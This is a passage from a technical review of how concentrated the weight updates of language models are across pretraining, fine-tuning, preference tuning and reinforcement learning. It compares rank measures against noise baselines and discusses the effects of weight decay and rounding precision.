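Unrestricted training had the largest gap, so its strongest direction stood out more than in any of the restricted methods. It also had a fuller tail than most of them. The methods that build low-rank parts into the model produced fewer small singular values in the attention value and output matrices than unrestricted training did. A single rank number would describe either the dominant direction or the tail of the unrestricted updates, but not both.

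These results have no noise baseline, so they do not show whether the tail reflects learning or noise. The count of singular values above 0.1 also depends on the size of the update, so doubling every entry of ΔW raises the count without changing the shape of the spectrum. There is a weak hint that the tail matters. At each of the three sizes, checkpoints whose recent updates had a higher effective rank tended to do better on 11 downstream tasks, with rank correlations of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.18. But each correlation pools 30 checkpoints from six training methods and several stages of training, so the cause could be something else that changes along with the rank.

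Shivagunde and colleagues also plotted the singular values of the difference between the last and first checkpoints. They do not describe the first checkpoint as the random initialization, and their example interval runs from step 1,000 to step 2,000, so the difference may leave out the earliest steps. That would be a serious gap, because Zhao and colleagues found that the rank their method chose grew mostly early in training.

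Huang and colleagues took their 500-step updates from a much larger model, which has 8 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for any given token. They joined each layer's query, key and value matrices. In the healthy run, the energy of these updates spread over more directions at first, and then the spread levelled off. They caution that healthy updates can also be low-rank, so a low value alone does not indicate a fault.

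The rank of a recent update does not determine the rank of the total. Suppose each 500-step window adds the same rank-one drift, with a singular value of 1, plus fresh random noise whose largest singular value is 10. The noise hides the drift within any one window. After 400 windows, the drift has grown to 400, but the noise has grown only to about 10 × √400 = 200 because it partly cancels. The total then has one dominant direction. Huang and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain how small, consistent rounding errors build up into a low-rank component.

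Low-rank updates can also add up to a high-rank total. If each of 400 windows changes the matrix along one new direction, every recent update has rank one but the total has rank 400. GaLore is a less extreme case. It confines the gradient at each step to a low-rank subspace, yet among the methods Shivagunde and colleagues compared, its total change had the spectrum closest to that of unrestricted training, so its low-rank steps evidently added up to a change with a full tail.

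### The spectrum of the weights settles early

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, tracked the singular values of the weights themselves during pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights on FineWeb, another collection of web text, and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion weights on C4. They used AdamW, and also trained the smaller GPT-2 with Muon, a newer optimiser.

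They divide the singular values of W by their sum, which gives the shares q from the previous section, and measure how much the list of shares changes from one step to the next:

$$\hat\Sigma_t = \frac{\Sigma_t}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t)}, \qquad \Delta\Sigma_t = \big\| \hat\Sigma_{t+1} - \hat\Sigma_t \big\|_F$$

Here Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, tr Σ is their sum, and the double bars stand for the square root of the energy. In the smallest GPT-2, this variation peaked at around 0.01 and fell to around 0.0001 after about 1,000 steps. The loss on held-out text dropped from about 10 to about 4 over the same period and continued to fall slowly afterwards. The weights took far longer than the spectrum to approach their final values.

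It would be tempting to conclude that training sets up its few important directions in the first 1,000 steps and then only refines them. The data do not support that much, because a matrix can keep exactly the same singular values while its directions turn:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

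W₀ and W_T have the same spectrum, with singular values of 2 and 1, but ΔW has rank two, with singular values of about 2.83 and 1.41. We therefore can't infer the rank of the update from a settled spectrum. The weights approach their final values slowly, which suggests that much of the rotation of the singular vectors happens after the spectrum has settled.

One of their comparisons also makes the spectrum look more settled than it is. They compute the cosine similarity between the current and the final spectrum, and do the same for the weights. Two unrelated random weight matrices have a cosine similarity near zero, but two sorted lists of positive numbers tend to have a high one even when they differ a lot. For example, the spectrum of a random square matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the spectrum of a matrix whose singular values are all equal. The step-to-step variation above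 does not have this problem.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the early settling to the growth of the weights. They prove, for a transformer with one layer and one head, that the variation eventually stays below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. A step of a given size changes the shape of a large matrix less than that of a small one. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, weights that grow at every step, and weight matrices that stay well away from low rank. Consistent with the role of the learning rate in this bound, the variation dropped immediately when they cut the learning rate tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300. Weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, kept the variation higher in the 0.5-billion-weight LLaMA. With decay, the loss was the same as without it for about 60,000 steps and lower after that.

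*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) also studies the singular values and vectors of weights during training, including in Pythia, a family of open language models, but it too analyzes W and not ΔW. None of these studies subtracts the random initial weights from those of a trained language model with more than a billion weights. This could be done with Pythia, because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training, including the untrained model.

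### Weight decay puts the random start into the update

Anyone who makes that measurement will have to deal with weight decay, which adds −(1 − c)W₀ to ΔW, where c is the fraction of the random start that survives. The earlier formula for c assumed a constant learning rate. To allow for a schedule, write η_t for the learning rate at step t, and u_t for Adam's step before it is multiplied by the learning rate:

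$$W_t = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\, W_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

After two steps, substitution gives

$$W_2 = (1-\eta_2\lambda)(1-\eta_1\lambda)\, W_0 - (1-\eta_2\lambda)\,\eta_1 u_1 - \eta_2 u_2$$

Each step shrinks everything that came before it, including the random start. After T steps the result is

$$W_T = c\,W_0 + G, \qquad c = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\Big)$$

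$$G = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1-\eta_s\lambda)\Big)\, u_t$$

Here G is the learned part, the sum of Adam's steps, each shrunk by all the decay that came after it. Subtracting W₀ gives

$$\Delta W = G - (1-c)\, W_0$$

The random part grows with the length of the run. For a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it grows as follows:

| Steps | Surviving fraction c | Energy of the random part of ΔW, as a share of the energy of W₀ |
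|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 7% |
| 30,000 | 0.41 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 90% |

The learning rates affect these figures only through their sum, so a schedule changes the figures. If the learning rate falls from 0.0003 to zero along a cosine curve over 100,000 steps, it averages 0.00015. At the end, c is about 0.22 and the random part holds about 60% of the energy of W₀.

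Suppose, for example, that W₀ is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, so its energy is about 419. Suppose also that the learned part G is unrelated to W₀, has the same energy, and has exactly ten nonzero singular values, all equal. On its own, G has a k90 of 9 and a stable rank of 10.

With the settings in the table, ΔW after 10,000 steps has a k90 of 10 and a stable rank of about 11, so the random part hardly matters. After 100,000 steps, with the same G, k90 is about 390 and the stable rank is about 19. Someone using the energy rank would conclude that the update had spread from ten directions to nearly 400, though the learned part had not changed. The stable rank is less misleading because the random part adds energy but hardly affects the strongest direction.

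The same effect could create a false trend. The energy rank of ΔW would climb steadily across checkpoints as the random initial weights decayed, and this would look just like the gradual rank growth that theories of training predict. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used no weight decay, so their runs don't have this problem.

### How to remove the random part before measuring

With a saved copy of W₀ and the learning-rate schedule, the correction is exact. Compute c from the schedule, and measure the singular values of

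$$G = W_T - c\,W_0$$

instead of those of W_T − W₀. This relies on the decoupled decay of Loshchilov and Hutter. With the older kind of decay, the start does not shrink by one common factor, and no single c removes it.

If the schedule is unknown, one can estimate c from the weights:

$$\hat c = \frac{\langle W_T, W_0 \rangle}{\langle W_0, W_0 \rangle}$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. A random matrix with a million entries is almost orthogonal to any unrelated matrix. If G is unrelated to W₀ and has the same energy, the error of this estimate is about 0.001.

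Both values of c are worth computing even when the schedule is known, because G is partly related to W₀. The gradients depend on the starting weights, and the network may come to rely on some of its initial random structure. Adam's steps would then partly restore what weight decay removes. If c is 0.05 from the schedule and 0.20 from the estimate, the learned part contains about 0.15 W₀. Adam's steps added this component, so it should be kept when measuring everything the optimiser did, but removed when measuring only the new directions that training found.

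The same problem arises between any two checkpoints, because the change between them includes the part of the earlier weights that decay removed. At the learning rate of 0.0005 that Huang and colleagues used, and a decay coefficient of 0.1, this part is about 2.5% of the earlier weights after 500 steps. Late in training, a 500-step update is small, so this part could be a noticeable share of it. Multiplying the earlier checkpoint by the fraction that survives decay, before subtracting it from the later one, removes this part.

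When a developer releases only the final model, W₀ is unavailable. After a long run, one can measure the rank of the trained weights instead, because they are almost equal to the learned part. When c is 0.05, W_T retains only 0.25% of the energy of the random start. After a short run, there is no good substitute for W₀. The earlier warning against inferring the rank of ΔW from the rank of W applies to fine-tuning and short runs, where W is mostly the starting matrix.

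This also limits the point that Boix-Adserà and colleagues make about full-rank trained weights. The random initialization can explain the full rank in runs without weight decay, like theirs. After a long run with weight decay, too little of the initialization remains to explain a high rank, so if the trained weights are spread over many directions, the learned part is too.

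## Are the updates of fine-tuning low-rank?

Fine-tuning updates are easier to measure than pretraining updates because developers usually publish the starting weights, and most runs are too short for weight decay to remove much of them. Researchers have measured the updates in models with up to 32 billion weights, but they still disagree about whether the updates are low-rank, mostly because they use different measures of rank and partly because of rounding.

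### What LoRA's success implies

Hu and colleagues used LoRA to adapt GPT-3 with updates of rank one or two. Their success shows that a low-rank update can work. Many people also took it as a sign that full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, makes low-rank updates, but an unrestricted optimiser might instead settle on one of the many high-rank updates that also work.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) examined whether full fine-tuning produces a low-rank update. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, which is called continued pretraining. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, full fine-tuning ended with 26.3% correct programs, compared with 22.4% for the best LoRA run, at rank 256.

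A 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix from layer 26 needed about 2,000 directions to hold 90% of its energy, both before and after fine-tuning. The update's spectrum had a similar shape on a smaller scale, so the update was also spread over about half of the available directions. Measured across all layers, the update's k90 was already 10 to 100 times as large as a typical LoRA rank at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and it kept growing with more data. It was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

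For comparison, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 2,090 directions (51%) to hold 90% of its energy. By this measure, the query update is close to noise. Matrix shape also explains part of the difference between feed-forward and attention matrices, because a random matrix the size of Llama's feed-forward matrices (4,096 by 11,008) needs about 71% of its directions to hold the same share of energy.

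Biderman and colleagues added weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix, found that the resulting spectrum was much like that of the fine-tuned weights, and concluded that the fine-tuned spectra were not unusual. But Weyl's inequality implies this result for any small update, whether or not it is concentrated in a few directions, because the spectrum of the sum is mostly that of the pretrained matrix. Testing whether the update resembles noise requires comparing the update itself with noise.

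They cautioned that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find them, and that rebuilding a weight matrix may take more directions than doing the task. They measured spectra only for continued pretraining, and suggested that instruction fine-tuning might give lower-rank updates.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

Altaf fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, each for three passes over 10,000 instructions with answers, and compared the weight updates with noise under five measures. Training used AdamW with its running averages stored in 8 bits and a learning rate of 0.00002. There was no weight decay and the weights stayed in 32-bit precision, so neither decay nor rounding could have produced the tail of these updates.

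The table gives each measure as a percentage of full rank, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. The last row gives the share of energy in the strongest direction.

| Measure | Qwen: update | Qwen: pretrained weights | Qwen: noise | SmolLM2: update | SmolLM2: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (τ = 0.01) | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 75.5% | 90.8% |
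| k90 | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% | 43.9% | 65.9% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% | 14.5% | 66.8% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Energy in the strongest direction | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The k90 of the Qwen update, 54%, is close to the "about half" of Biderman and colleagues, but the two studies differ on how far the update is from noise. Altaf at first had the same impression as Biderman and colleagues, because the threshold count put the update at 97% of full rank and noise at 99.6%. Yet the stable rank of the same update is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction holds about seven times as large a share of the energy as the strongest direction of noise.

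An update can have a low stable rank and still need hundreds of directions to hold 90% of its energy. In Qwen's query matrices, which have 896 directions, the average stable rank is about 29, compared with 226 for noise. The strongest direction therefore holds roughly 3% or 4% of the energy, far more than it would by chance. The other 895 directions hold the remaining 96% or so, and their strength falls off slowly, so it still takes hundreds of directions to reach 90%.

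With the strongest direction removed from both, the stable rank of the Qwen update is 12.6% of full rank, against 44.0% for noise, so the result does not depend on a single direction. The threshold count, however, depends heavily on its cutoff. When Altaf raised the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value, the count fell to 79% for Qwen and 46% for SmolLM2, while it stayed at 96% for noise.

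Concentration also varies with the type of matrix. The stable rank of Qwen's query updates is nearly eight times lower than that of noise, but the stable rank of its value updates is only about two times lower. In SmolLM2 the value updates are as concentrated as the others, so weaker concentration is not a general property of value matrices.

On average, the updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, by 46% to 48% on stable rank in Qwen and 75% to 86% in SmolLM2, for both instructions and ordinary text. But in Qwen's narrowing feed-forward matrix, the instruction update and the pretrained weights are about equally concentrated. Under the threshold count, Qwen's updates and pretrained weights differ very little overall. This may be why Biderman and colleagues, who used k90, found the two spectra so similar.

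### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and shuffled words

To test whether concentrated updates are specific to instruction tuning, Altaf repeated the runs on Wikipedia articles, on Python files, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. All of these runs used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens. Because Python files are long, the code runs took fewer than half as many optimiser steps, so Altaf added code runs that matched the number of steps rather than tokens. The table gives stable rank as a percentage of full rank.

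| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Python code, steps matched to instructions | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Noise | 43.6% | 35.4% |

On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates are almost equally concentrated. On SmolLM2, the concentration depends on the type of text. Repeating the runs with another random seed changed the values by at most 0.03 percentage points, so the seed does not explain this difference. But the instruction update is not unusual, since its concentration lies between those of the Wikipedia and code updates.

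The code runs with more steps gave less concentrated updates in both models. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues' finding that k90 grows with more data, and it suggests that longer fine-tuning increases the share of the update in the tail of the spectrum. The evidence is limited, though, to two training lengths on two small models.

Fine-tuning on shuffled text surprisingly gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in one direction for Qwen and 21% for SmolLM2. A model can learn little from shuffled text beyond how often each word occurs, and Qwen's training loss stayed high, at 5.4 compared with 2.2 on ordinary Wikipedia. A very low stable rank therefore does not show that a model has learned something compact and useful.

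Altaf tested one possible explanation, that the update mostly pushes the output towards common words. In the last third of the Qwen network, the strongest direction of the shuffled-text update had an average correlation of 0.33 with word frequency. But the correlation was 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code, so this tendency does not set shuffled text apart, and the result remains unexplained.

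Updates of similar shape can point in different directions, so Altaf also compared pairs of updates by their 16 strongest output directions. Identical sets of directions score 1, and random ones score 0.04 for Qwen and 0.02 for SmolLM2. Pairs of runs on the same kind of text, with different seeds and samples, scored 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 on SmolLM2. Pairs of runs on different kinds of text (instructions, Wikipedia and code) scored 0.20 to 0.22 on Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 on SmolLM2.

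The runs on different text thus share far more of their strongest output directions than would be expected by chance. But the cosine similarity between their full updates was nearly zero (at most 0.006). Altaf interprets this to mean that fine-tuning in general favours certain directions and uses them differently depending on the text.

### Released models

Because two small models and a few million tokens are limited evidence, Altaf also measured thirteen updates between published checkpoints, with no new training. Seven are from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, in models of up to 8 billion weights from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Three are the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and the other three produced models specialised in code or mathematics.

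The same split appears in all thirteen. The threshold count is 91% to 99% of full rank, while the stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The upper end comes from the last two OLMo stages, whose updates are so small that rounding makes up most of their tail. Without those two, the range is 1.6 to about 9.

Every update also has singular values larger than any that noise of the same total energy would produce. The average number per matrix ranges from 22 to 243 across the updates. The highest average is for Qwen3-8B, whose larger matrices have 4,096 directions. Even 243 is a small share of those directions, but it is much larger than the ranks of one or two that made LoRA famous.

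The heavily trained specialist models have updates 89% to 156% as large as the pretrained weights, against 1% to 13% for the instruction-tuned releases. The specialists' stable ranks are 19% to 20% of full rank, compared with about 43% for noise. The two larger specialists have less concentrated updates than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 5%, as one would expect if long training fills in the tail of the singular value spectrum. But Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, at 28%, has the least concentrated update of all thirteen models, even though that update is much smaller than the specialists', and Altaf has no explanation for this. The developers' recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the amount of training.

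### Is post-training superficial if the rank of W stays the same?

Post-training fine-tunes a raw language model into an assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it mostly teaches the model a style of answering and adds little ability. Wu and colleagues saw support for this hypothesis in Llama and Qwen models, where the effective rank of each weight matrix W stayed at about 85% of full rank.

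Altaf's random updates of the same size also left it nearly constant. The real updates changed it less than the random ones, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8. That difference is a sign of structure, but one can only see it by comparing the two.

A method from Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, helps explain why the rank of W barely moves. They write the update in the singular directions of the pretrained matrix. For a square matrix W₀ with singular value decomposition U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, this gives

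$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0, \qquad W_T = U_0\,(\Sigma_0 + P)\,V_0^\top$$

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing pairs of input and output directions. The off-diagonal entries connect the input direction of one pair to the output direction of another. To a first approximation, each singular value of W changes only by the matching diagonal entry:

$$\sigma_i(W_T) \approx \sigma_i(W_0) + P_{ii}$$

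The approximation is good for large, well-separated singular values and worse for small, closely spaced ones. For a matrix with 4,096 singular directions, P has 4,096 diagonal entries and nearly 17 million off-diagonal ones. A random update therefore puts only about 0.02% of its energy on the diagonal, and the rest hardly changes the singular values of W.

Real updates behave similarly. Qi and colleagues applied the method to published checkpoints from 12 post-training pipelines, for models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The diagonal held at most 1.1% of the update's energy except in two heavily trained pipelines. The singular values of W before and after each training stage always had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, so post-training mostly reconnects the existing directions. In 24 of the 25 stages that improved mathematics scores, the models kept nearly all of the gain without the diagonal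 part of the update.

The other weakness in the argument is that effective rank does not measure whether an update damages the model. Altaf tested random updates to Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The most informative version of the test replaced the real update with one that had the same singular values but random directions, so every rank measure of ΔW is identical for the two. The real update gives a working assistant that solves 64.5% of the problems in its own chat format, while the random one solves 5.8%. The usefulness of an update therefore depends on its directions, which its spectrum does not describe.

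Altaf checked whether the randomly updated models scored poorly only because their answers were cut off. Many answers did hit the length limit, but of those that finished, only 7% to 8% were right, against 63% for the untouched base model. A random update also reduced the fine-tuned assistant's accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was misleading here. On Wikipedia, it rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with a random update but to 50.1 with the real one, because an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well.

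Altaf tested one small model on one type of task and does not conclude that post-training is deep. The effective rank of W cannot settle that question, and the shape of ΔW helps little, since instruction tuning and training on Wikipedia produce updates of nearly the same shape. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires evidence from the model's behaviour.

### Preference tuning

Post-training usually trains a model on example answers first and then on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question, to make the better one more likely. Altaf ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with 10,000 such pairs. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half, so there was no overall preference to learn.

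On about 190 new pairs, the real DPO model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and 74% in a repeat run with another seed, while the control was at chance, with 51%. Yet the updates were the same size and had nearly identical spectra. The stable rank was 5.3% of full rank for the real run and 5.5% for the control, against 43.6% for noise. So almost none of the concentration came from learning preferences, at least at the modest strength of preference that this small model reached.

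The directions of the updates did reflect what the model learned. The updates from the two real runs had a cosine similarity of 0.084, although the runs shared only 16% of their pairs. The second real run and the control also shared 16%, but their updates had a similarity of 0.001. The first real run and the control used the same pairs, and their updates had a similarity of 0.040. However, Altaf had only one control run, and some of the agreement may come from the shared pairs.

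In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked the singular values of the weight updates during training with DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 12 combinations of model (Qwen or Llama), method and data, a few leading singular values separated from the rest, but a visible tail remained.

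Their detailed example is another Qwen2.5-0.5B run. The median effective rank of its updates hardly changed, going from 43.6 at step 31 to 41.5 at step 93 and 42.0 at step 837. The spectrum changed more. The largest singular value grew from 0.0014 to 0.0170 and the second largest from 0.0012 to 0.0069, so the relative distance between them, or spectral gap, rose from 14% to 59%. The effective rank misses most of this change because it is based on the entropy of unsquared singular values, which gives the largest ones little weight.

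These updates came from LoRA at rank 64, which caps their effective rank at 64. The product of two random thin matrices of that size would have an effective rank of about 63, so the measured 42 is clearly, though not dramatically, lower than chance would give. The "tail" in this study consists of directions 17 to 64, while in Altaf's full fine-tuning runs it consists of hundreds of directions. A LoRA run can therefore show that training does not collapse onto two or three directions, but not how long the tail would be without the rank limit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also loaded the 16 leading directions and the tail separately, and the leading directions produced most of the visible change in behaviour.

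### Reinforcement learning

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, report spectra from reinforcement learning on a much larger model, a 32-billion-weight code model from Meta. They trained it from the same starting weights under different rewards. One reward accepted any program that passed tests on small inputs, and another also required programs to run fast enough on large inputs. They then subtracted one trained model's weights from the other's and decomposed the difference.

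The ten strongest directions held only 10% to 19% of the energy of this difference. The strongest fifth of all directions held no more than 80% for any type of matrix. Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the matrices is low-rank, which is right if low-rank means that a few directions are enough to store the difference.

For comparison, a random square matrix with 4,096 directions has about 1% of its energy in the top ten and 54% in the top fifth. The published figures also put an upper limit on the stable rank. If ten directions hold at least 10% of the energy, the strongest must hold at least 1%, so the stable rank is at most 100, compared with about 1,024 for the random matrix. The weight difference therefore has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, as Altaf's updates do.

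It is also not a cumulative update in the usual sense, because neither model is the starting point of the other:

$$W_{\text{strict}} - W_{\text{loose}} = \Delta W_{\text{strict}} - \Delta W_{\text{loose}}$$

The difference between the two runs omits anything they learned in common. If reinforcement learning on programming problems pushes every run along the same few strong directions, these cancel, and the published figures understate how concentrated the full updates are. If the runs mostly share the tail of weaker directions, the figures overstate it. Measuring each run's update directly, by subtracting the common starting weights, would settle this.

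*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods more directly, though without reinforcement learning spectra. The team trained vision-language Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion weights to count objects, read clocks and solve jigsaws. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used answers written by GPT-5.5. In their own method, ReDraft, the model corrected its wrong answers with the expert answer in view and was then fine-tuned on the corrected versions. In self-distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned to predict each next token as it would have with the expert answer in view.

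Supervised fine-tuning on outside answers gave the most concentrated updates in all six combinations of task and model size. The averages were:

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | ReDraft | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy effective rank | 1,398 | 1,455 | 1,506 |
| Energy in the strongest direction | about 8% | about 7% | about 6% |
| Energy in the top 1% of directions | about 35% | about 30% | about 29% |

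Zhang, Wu and colleagues report the last two measures as shares of the matrix's size, which is the square root of its energy, so the table squares them to give shares of energy. On either scale, the methods differ much less from each other than from noise, which has about 4% of its energy in the top 1% of directions. The effective ranks are about 67% to 70% of the maximum for these models.

They also cite Cai and colleagues (2026), who found that on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's corrections to its own answers, changes the weights in fewer directions than reinforcement learning does. Together, the results hint that updates spread over more directions as training relies more on the model's own answers. But the results come from different models and tasks, and nobody has compared all the methods in one experiment.

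Qi and colleagues found no clean geometric difference between supervised and reinforcement learning updates across their 12 pipelines. In one pair, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning started from the same Qwen3-14B model, with controlled data and compute, and produced updates that were nearly identical in size and direction. The order of training mattered more. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, its update was almost orthogonal to the earlier one within the pretrained singular directions. So the choice of method may matter less than the data, the amount of training and the starting point.

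### Measure, training method and precision

The table lists a noise value next to each result to make the studies easier to compare. The noise values for Altaf are measured, and the others come from random-matrix theory.

| Study | Model and training | Weights behind the measurement | Measure | Result | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning on code | Checkpoints of their own runs | k90, one query matrix | About 50% of full rank | 51% |
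| Altaf | Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning on instructions | 32-bit weights | k90 | 54% | 72% |
| Altaf | The same run | 32-bit weights | Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |
| Altaf | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 32-bit weights | Stable rank | 5.3% | 43.6% |
| Altaf | OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | Released 16-bit checkpoints | Threshold count | 92% | 99% |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, preference tuning with LoRA at rank 64 | Product of the two LoRA matrices, no subtraction | Entropy effective rank | 42 out of 64 | About 63 |
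| Zheng and colleagues | 32-billion-weight code model, reinforcement learning | Two trained models, subtracted from each other | Energy in the top ten directions | 10–19% | About 1% |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, supervised fine-tuning | Checkpoints of their own runs | Energy in the top 1% of directions | About 35% | About 4% |
| Qi and colleagues | 12 pipelines, supervised and reinforcement learning | Released checkpoints | Cosine similarity of the singular values of W before and after | Above 0.9999 | Near 1 for any small update |

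Only Biderman and colleagues found an update at the noise level. Their measure gives the head little weight, and their model had seen billions of tokens of new text; either could explain the result. The measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Altaf's k90 for small fine-tuning runs is about a quarter below noise. Measuring the stable rank of the update from the 20-billion-token Llama run would show how much of the head remains after long training.

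Precision matters most for reinforcement learning because its updates are small. In the pipelines that Qi and colleagues studied, a reinforcement learning stage changed the weights by 0.004 to 0.17 times as much as all of post-training did. If post-training changes the weights by 10%, about what Altaf found for OLMo 2 1B, then reinforcement learning changes them by 0.04% to 1.7%. Developers release the weights in BF16, which has a resolution of roughly 0.4% of a weight, so many of these updates are near or below that limit.

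Altaf notes that *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reported updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning at 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank. These figures are weak evidence that the updates are spread across many directions, because the paper measured numerical rank. Random noise has about as high a numerical rank, and so would a concentrated update with a little rounding error.

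The claim that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of the weights comes from the same study by Mukherjee and colleagues. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, the 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has zeros in 99.9% of its entries and a rank of 1,000. Rounding can also make an update sparse but high-rank, by erasing the small changes and leaving the rest scattered over the matrix. In the OLMo 2 reinforcement learning stage, rounding left about half of the entries of ΔW at exactly zero, yet the threshold count is 92%.

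Altaf's DPO runs avoid this problem because the weights stayed in 32 bits, but they cover only one small model and an Adam-type optimiser, so they don't show what plain SGD would do. For full-parameter reinforcement learning, the cleanest way to measure the update would be to subtract the starting weights from the 32-bit master copy, which developers seldom release.

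## Why would updates concentrate in a few directions?

Fine-tuning updates have a few strong singular directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the few measurements from pretraining look broadly similar. Researchers have proposed several causes, ranging from how a single gradient is computed to the gradual effect of weight decay. Some would make ΔW itself low-rank, while others would make the trained matrix W low-rank but leave ΔW full-rank. The simplest would only produce a few strong directions, without reducing the number of weak ones.

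### One outer product per token

Take a weight matrix W that receives a vector x for each token and returns y = Wx. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, produces an error vector δ for the same token, whose entries give the rate at which the loss would rise if each entry of y grew. Entry a of y is the sum of W_ab x_b over all b. Raising the weight W_ab by a tiny amount therefore raises the loss by δ_a x_b times that amount. So the gradient for one token is the outer product δxᵀ, a matrix of rank one, and a batch of N tokens adds up N of them:

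$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_i^\top$$

*Backward Lens* (2024) shows that the rank of a weight matrix's gradient is at most the number of tokens. *DAGER* (2024) applies the same bound to the query, key and value matrices. Their gradients cannot have full rank when the batch has fewer tokens than the matrix's width. For example, if a training step uses 200 tokens, the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has rank at most 200.

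The rank can also be far below the number of tokens. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) bounds it by the number of independent input vectors or independent error vectors, whichever is smaller. Two tokens are enough for an example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

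Both sums use the same inputs. The gradient on the left has rank two because its two errors point in different directions, while the gradient on the right has rank one because one error is twice the other.

The small transformers in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) were trained on problems that all end in an equals sign, and only the attention at that last position affects the answer. Each head therefore uses a single query vector, so its query and key gradients have rank one no matter how many tokens it trains on. Across four heads, four directions held 99% of the energy of the trained query matrix, whether or not the model learned to generalise.

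Pretraining a language model is close to the opposite case, because the batches are huge and the text is varied. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the error signal at the output of Pythia-1B, meaning the gradient with respect to the scores the model gives each possible next token. Fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of this signal, but accounting for 99.9% required up to 30,000 in a batch of 500,000 tokens. The signal is not a weight gradient, but it already has a dominant set of directions and a long tail of weaker ones.

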